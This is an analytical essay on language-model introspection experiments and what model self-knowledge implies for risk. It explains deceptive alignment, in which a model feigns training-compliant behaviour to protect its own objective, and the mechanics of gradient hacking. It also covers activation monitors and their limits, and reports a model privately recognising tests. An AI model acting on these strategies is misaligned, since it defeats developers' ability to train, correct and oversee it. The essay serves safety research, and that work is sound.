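Every output of a language model depends on its activations. When a model judges the sentiment of a film review, it uses its representation of the sentiment, but nobody would call this introspection. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes a model print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations become unusually large. The reports could be very accurate, but the rule would work like a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke without representing anything about its own sensor. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, but some programming languages have a feature called reflection,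 which also lets a program obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, even in a careful experiment. Dillon Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. They gave each person random weights for five attributes, but included only the people's choices in the training data. When they asked GPT-4o how much each attribute mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The original GPT-4o couldn't guess these weights, which, according to Singh and colleagues, rules out common sense as an explanation. However, the model could have stored facts about the weights during fine-tuning and then recalled them without observing its decisions.

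Other experiments fail the first requirement. Li Ji-An and others sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and gave the model labelled examples in its prompt. The model learned to predict the group of a new sentence, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But the groups often followed the sentences' meaning. When Singh and colleagues defined new groups using a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group. A classifier that saw only the input vectors did at least as well as the model on the groups that the original experiment had formed from the main patterns in the activations.

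Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others, who asked models to predict whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt would dominate internally. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", correctly predicted the strength of Llama-3-70B's own knowledge 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself. The names may have been enough because models know more about some subjects than others. These controls show that the published results don't require privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that the results of a better version of either experiment might require it.

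### Noticing an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoid this problem by changing the activations but not the prompt. To get a vector for a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a text in capital letters and subtracted those on an ordinary text. He then told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

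Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Given the "all caps" vector, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. In 100 trials without an inserted concept, the production models never reported one. Opus 4.1 also reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that would reveal the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own repeated mentions of shouting. Lindsey stresses in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability "emerged without training".

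Another experiment tested whether Claude used such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude said it was an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to Claude's activations on the text before the word, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text.

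Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without going through the model's own output. He also requires the model to have an internal representation of the state itself, similar to the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues want. He acknowledges that he didn't demonstrate this directly. His evidence is that the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether it notices an unusual thought. A vector for "shouting" might make a model say "shouting", but wouldn't by itself make it say that it had noticed an unusual thought. Lindsey also warns that the ability is highly unreliable and that other details in the reports, such as how intense the thought felt, may be invented.

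### Detecting interference or detecting something odd

Singh and colleagues point out that Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model would give the same answers if it detected only that its state was unusual, for whatever reason. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This prompt could make the model's state unusual without the researchers altering its activations.

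They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they tried open ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced his basic result, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But both models also reported injected thoughts when the concept came only from the prompt. That mistake is partly understandable, since a model that had just read that it was obsessed with sushi could give only two answers, and neither mentioned the prompt.

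When a third answer was added for interference through the prompt, that explanation no longer applied. Llama then performed near chance, most often answering that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also reproduced much of Lindsey's result but failed the test with three answers. This is good evidence that these models detect something odd without identifying its source. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which may use a different mechanism.

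Singh and colleagues recognize that the test doesn't settle the question of second-order computation either. A model could represent its own states but fail the test because it can't tell where they came from. It could also pass without representing its states at all, by learning the typical signs of each kind of interference.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, extensively replicated Lindsey's detection experiment in large open models. The models could detect a change even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept, and they often guessed a common, concrete one instead. Claude did name the concept in Lindsey's successful trials, so either Claude has more information about the change or the experiments differ in some other way.

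In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the network. They found that detection involved many directions in the activations, rather than a single one, and feed-forward networks spread through the model. This is evidence against detection based on one simple cue, such as the size of the activations. But the paper also describes the process as anomaly detection, as Singh and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible, though neither shows that the model represents its own states as such.

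Macar and colleagues also found that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and that models have more of it than they normally show. Removing the activation directions that produce refusals improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained vector improved it by about 75%. Singh and colleagues cite a Qwen model that was fine-tuned to detect altered activations and did so 95.5% of the time, with no false alarms. However, training a model for this task may give it a new detector, in which case the result doesn't show what the model could do before.

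### Translating activations in practice

Someone who wants to know what a model is computing may not care whether it introspects, because an explanation is useful if it is accurate and easy to obtain. Barez and colleagues list having models interpret themselves as one of six research orientations in the field.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* shows that a language model can describe its own activations after little training. The training leaves the model unchanged and fits only a small adapter, which adjusts an activation before it enters the model in place of a word. The adapter has only a few thousand trained numbers, whereas a full matrix for converting vectors of 4,096 entries would need almost 17 million. It learns from pairs of vectors and descriptions, and the model's descriptions are sometimes more accurate than the ones in the training data. The small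 size of the adapter suggests that the model could already interpret its activations fairly well if they were in a suitable form.

The adapter could also often recover a fact that the model had used but not stated. For example, a model can name the currency of the country whose capital is Nairobi without mentioning Kenya, and a description of its activations might reveal that it used "Kenya" as an intermediate step. But "Kenya" can be worked out from the question alone, so the objection about input text also applies here. A stronger test would use questions that the model gets wrong and check whether the description reveals the wrong intermediate fact.

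Activation oracles are more general. Adam Karvonen and others trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language, and Anthropic lists the work among its interpretability research from December 2025. A researcher can ask an oracle for a description of the activations or ask something specific, such as whether they represent the model's user as likely to be a child.

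These methods need examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. One copy of the target model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the activation.

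This training doesn't directly reward text for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which a false statement helps the reconstruction, but the text read like plausible explanations and became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A reader could also guess that a suspicious prompt is a test, so it matters that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods.

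Such tools are becoming more important because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. Lindsey writes that turning activations into text has been more successful, and some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on it. He doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

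## What this implies for the risk from models that model themselves

Anthropic's monitors translate a model's activations so that people can find out what it is computing. The model could also use such information. If it accurately understood its own workings and how training would change it, it might act on that understanding in ways its developers did not intend.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out this worry a year before GPT-3 appeared. They described a model that has an objective of its own but behaves as training demands, because training would otherwise change it. They call this deceptive alignment. For a self-model to be dangerous in this way, four things have to be true:

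1. The trained model contains an optimizer.
2. The optimizer has an objective of its own, which lasts beyond the current prompt and the next weight update.
3. The model represents the fact that training is shaping it, and roughly what training rewards.
4. Its predictions about training are good enough to act on.

Hubinger and colleagues also require the model to expect that the threat of modification will eventually end. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid five times, and its weights are updated only after the first two runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. The example depends on the agent's objective covering all five runs. An agent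 that cared only about the current run would go to B immediately, and training would correct it.

### Is in-context gradient descent a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model meets it.

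A transformer that fits an inner regression by gradient descent can reasonably be called an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights, and the transformer does this on a small scale.

It is less clear that the transformer represents its objective explicitly. Von Oswald and colleagues' linear attention layer computes the error on each example, but it never computes the loss, and its matrices work only for squared error. To reduce the absolute error instead, it would need the sign of each error, which a linear layer can't compute. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about their work, reproduces a discussion in which the commenter nostalgebraist calls the label "optimizer" vacuous for a system that can't adapt to a change of objective. Any program optimizes some function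 if you can choose the function afterwards. This objection goes a little too far here, since a second layer works on the errors that remain after the first, as an optimizer would. But the layer is not a general-purpose optimizer that could switch to a new objective.

Hubinger and colleagues also set aside models whose training task is itself optimization, which they call meta-optimization. The transformers in the original regression experiments fall under this exception, because training rewarded them for nothing except fitting the examples in a prompt. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tried to remove this difficulty by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. The sequences were artificial, and each had its own hidden rule for producing the next vector from earlier ones. The proposed inner loss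 for a linear rule is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φ sₜ‖²

where sₜ is the vector at step t, the sum runs over the steps so far, and Φ is the inner model's matrix of weights. Their construction requires each position to hold both the current vector and the previous one. In a trained network with seven softmax layers, a simple linear readout could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so training had apparently produced this arrangement. The task is more natural than regression, but a network can still do well on it only by working out each sequence's rule. It is therefore closer to the excluded case than ordinary text would be.

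Even if we grant the label, this kind of optimizer poses little danger. The prompt sets the inner loss, and the loss disappears with the prompt. Given (1, 2) and (2, 4), the layer moves an inner weight towards 2. If the next prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6), it moves a new inner weight towards 3. The layer has no mechanism for preserving the old weight or obtaining more prompts like the earlier one. The inner weights sit in what von Oswald and colleagues call the model's short-term memory, so they can't carry an objective from one conversation to the next. The inner objective also closely matches the training objective, since fitting the earlier steps of a sequence is a good way to predict the next one.

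In the same forum discussion, the commenter davidad attaches more importance to the result, calling the original experiments "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Von Oswald and colleagues also use the term for their own networks, to stress that the procedure came from training rather than design. Before such experiments, one could doubt that gradient descent would ever build an optimizer inside a network, but it evidently does in small networks. If a small optimizer appears because it reduces the loss, a larger one that searches through plans might appear for the same reason. But searching through plans is a different ability from fitting a regression, and there is only weak evidence that language models even fit regressions by gradient descent.

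Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building an optimization algorithm into a model could make training less likely to produce another, and could let developers specify the built-in algorithm's objective. The test-time training layers described earlier have a built-in inner update, and developers do write its loss, but what that loss measures in practice still depends on the trained weights.

### An objective that outlasts the prompt

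Of the four premises, the lasting objective has the least support from research on self-knowledge and in-context learning. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear what would lead training to produce one. They think one is most likely to arise when good performance requires it, for instance when actions in one episode permanently affect later ones.

The harmful tendencies in emergent misalignment last from one conversation to the next because they are in the weights. But a tendency isn't necessarily an objective. A model can give reckless financial advice and bad medical advice without searching for ways to achieve a goal.

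To find an objective in the relevant sense, researchers would have to identify an internal state that represents a goal, show that the model uses it to choose between actions, and show that changing it changes the choices to match. They would then have to check whether the state survives further training and still guides behaviour. Swap tests could provide some of this evidence. Training models to complete long tasks may encourage longer-lasting goals, but a goal that lasts through a week-long project could still end with it and need not concern weight updates.

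### What a model would need to know

Representing its own training is much easier for a model than understanding the algorithm behind it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need any concept of that algorithm. It only needs to represent the pressure it is under, for example that answers users dislike become rarer. Deceptive alignment therefore doesn't require a special understanding of gradient descent.

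They describe two likely sources for this knowledge. Training could supply it, because each small piece of information about what training rewards can help a model score better. The model could also learn it from its inputs. For example, an agent that forecasts technology companies' share prices might receive data about current AI systems that could reveal something about its own situation. The training data for today's language models includes detailed explanations of how companies train such models. Using their activation reader, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6 represented some situations as tests without saying so. This is evidence that a model can represent its situation, though recognizing a test is different from representing what a weight update would do.

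How detailed the predictions must be depends on what the model would use them for. The agent on the grid only has to predict that going to B will lead to a correction. A language model could make a similarly rough prediction after reading a few articles about AI. But it would have to predict the effects of updates in much more detail to steer its training towards a particular result.

Models are still poor at such detailed predictions unless they have help. Without it, Blandfort and Pawar's models could hardly predict even their own behaviour in described situations. Qiu's forecasters needed training on thousands of results, and Claude Opus 5 needed records of similar experiments to forecast well. None of these studies tested whether a model could predict what training would do to its own objectives. Such a test would first require a model with an objective that researchers had identified.

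### Gradient hacking

Hubinger coined the term "gradient hacking" for when a deceptively aligned model deliberately acts so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. His post *Gradient hacking* presents this as a possibility. A later post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, explains why a model might have an advantage over its training algorithm. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, whereas a model might know something about where training could lead beyond that point.

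This would probably be very hard, because a model lacks most of the information that determines its next update. As in the objection to self-fine-tuning, no layer has access to what later layers will do with its output. The loss depends on the token that actually comes next, which the model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. The training software then averages the gradient over a batch of other texts, which the model processes separately. Knowing the theory of gradient descent perfectly wouldn't supply any of these facts.

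*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds that gradient descent tends to weaken any part of a network that makes the output worse, along with everything that connects that part to the output. This is because the algorithm calculates how much every weight contributes to the loss and updates all the weights at once. Suppose one part of a network produces the number h = 1, a connection multiplies it by c = 1, and the correct output is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 1 for both h and c. A learning rate of 0.1 reduces each of them to 0.9, and the output falls to 0.81.

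Conjecture also argues that a model can't bargain with gradient descent or threaten it, because its updates don't depend on past favours or on losses that a change might cause later. This is a problem for the simplest proposal, in which a model would protect its objective by making the loss rise if the objective changed. According to *extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, Hubinger no longer endorses his early example of this kind. Conjecture thinks genetic algorithms would be easier to influence, because they keep any change that improves the whole network and can leave harmful parts in place.

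Conjecture concludes that gradient hacking is probably impossible against an ideal version of gradient descent, at least for any appreciable length of time. It bases this partly on failed attempts to construct small examples by hand, which it concedes might only show a lack of creativity. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* describes a similar attempt by members of an open research community, who found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. Two failures to build an example by hand are weak evidence about what training might produce in a network with billions of weights, but they suggest that gradient hacking is unlikely to appear easily or by accident.

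The most important reply is that the argument applies to supervised training on fixed data, where the model's outputs don't affect what it trains on next. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, the model learns from its own outputs, so its behaviour already influences its updates. Conjecture accepts that this weakens its case. The lack of information about the batch is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Chance differences between batches average out over thousands of updates, so the general direction of training may be easier to predict than any single step.

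Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, which shows how poorly people can predict what a dataset will do to a model. A model would need to know considerably more than they do to steer its training reliably. But because people understand training so poorly, they also shouldn't be very confident about what is impossible.

The difficulty of gradient hacking is only partly reassuring about deceptive alignment. The agent on the grid avoids change by doing what training rewards, and it needs only a rough idea of what that is. It never influences how gradient descent works.

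### Four routes to a self-model

A model could learn about itself from its resemblance to algorithms like the ones that trained or run it, from reading about AI, from facts in its prompt, or from running experiments.

Resemblance currently seems the least worrying. A transformer may predict its own short answers well by simulating itself, but nobody has shown that performing attention helps it reason about attention, or that having been trained by gradient descent helps it predict training. Even if a transformer fits an inner regression by gradient descent, doing so would give it no information about the loss, batch or learning rate used in its own training.

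A model can learn much more from reading, including how developers train models, what they reward and how researchers test for misbehaviour. But this knowledge is mostly general and somewhat out of date, since the text describes earlier models. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might limit what a model can find out about its training objective, but doubt how far this is possible for systems that must operate in a world full of such information.

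A prompt can supply facts that a model did not learn from its training text. A model working in a company's code might see the training configuration, the results of earlier runs or a description of its own role. This information could improve its forecasts of training, as it did for Opus 5. Developers can control this information more easily than the contents of the training text, though a model needs some of it to do useful work on AI.

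A model that can run experiments doesn't need to understand itself in advance, because it can train a copy or a similar model and measure the result. Qiu and colleagues used this method to obtain the correct answers for their forecaster. It works whether or not the model has privileged access, and it can give answers specific to that model. On present evidence, this route carries the most risk. It provides the most accurate information, and a model doing training research may also be able to change code or data that affects later models, which it couldn't do just by reading about gradient descent.

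### AI research at Anthropic

The best recent evidence that models are taking part in this kind of research on a large scale comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

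The size of the effect is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

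AI may be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

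discoveries ∝ √(labour × computing power)

Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the current speed-up in labour is higher, at about ten times, because discoveries also become harder as the easier ones run out. Her estimate depends heavily on a very simple model of research, though informal estimates by Anthropic's staff are similar, at about twelve times.

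These findings concern the speed of research, not what models know about themselves, and they don't show that any model has used an experiment to pursue its own objective. Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match a human training method, suggests that much of the current speed-up may come from people and models working together. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

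The assessment does establish that models now help produce knowledge about how to train their successors. The results go into code, logs and documents that later models may read in their prompts. People can still follow this work more easily than what a model has learned from books, because experiments use computing power and leave records. That advantage depends on people having time to examine the records. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect automated research to make AI harder for humans to understand and control, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the first outcome is close. After METR's assessment, they forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow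 down.

### When self-explanation helps oversight

Accurate self-knowledge could also make models safer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and correctly reports that the applicant's postcode influenced the decision. A reviewer can run the case again without the postcode, confirm the influence and correct it. Without the report, the reviewer would have to guess which details to test. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help others predict the models' decisions, although some explanations mislead.

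A model's forecasts of how training would change it could be useful in the same way. If a model could predict that training on a dataset of customer conversations would also make it more flattering on medical questions, the developer could change the dataset first. The developer could check at least some forecasts by fine-tuning a copy of the model. Reliable forecasts might let developers catch unexpected effects like emergent misalignment before deploying a model.

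The same forecast would be dangerous in a model with a lasting objective of its own, because the model could use it to tell which behaviour training was likely to change. The risk therefore depends largely on whether people get the information in a form they can check or only the model has it. A reviewer can't use a prediction that is available only to the model, but an explanation they can test with an experiment helps oversight even if helping is not one of the model's objectives.

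How developers use explanations also matters. Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting models by their internal workings as well as their behaviour, and warned that the selection process might then have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Training a model until its explanations sound harmless carries a similar risk, because it rewards harmless-sounding explanations even if they are inaccurate. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding explanations only when experiments confirm them, and by keeping some checks out of training.

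Oversight doesn't always require the deployed model to know more about itself. Belinda Li and colleagues found that close relatives of a model could describe its features about as well as the model could. Developers could therefore train a separate copy to read activations and leave the deployed model unchanged. They might also be able to train a separate model to forecast the effects of fine-tuning, especially if different models respond to training in similar ways. However, a separate reader can become outdated when the deployed model changes, whereas Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations of itself can track such changes. Developers would have to test a separate reader again, and perhaps retrain it, after each substantial update.
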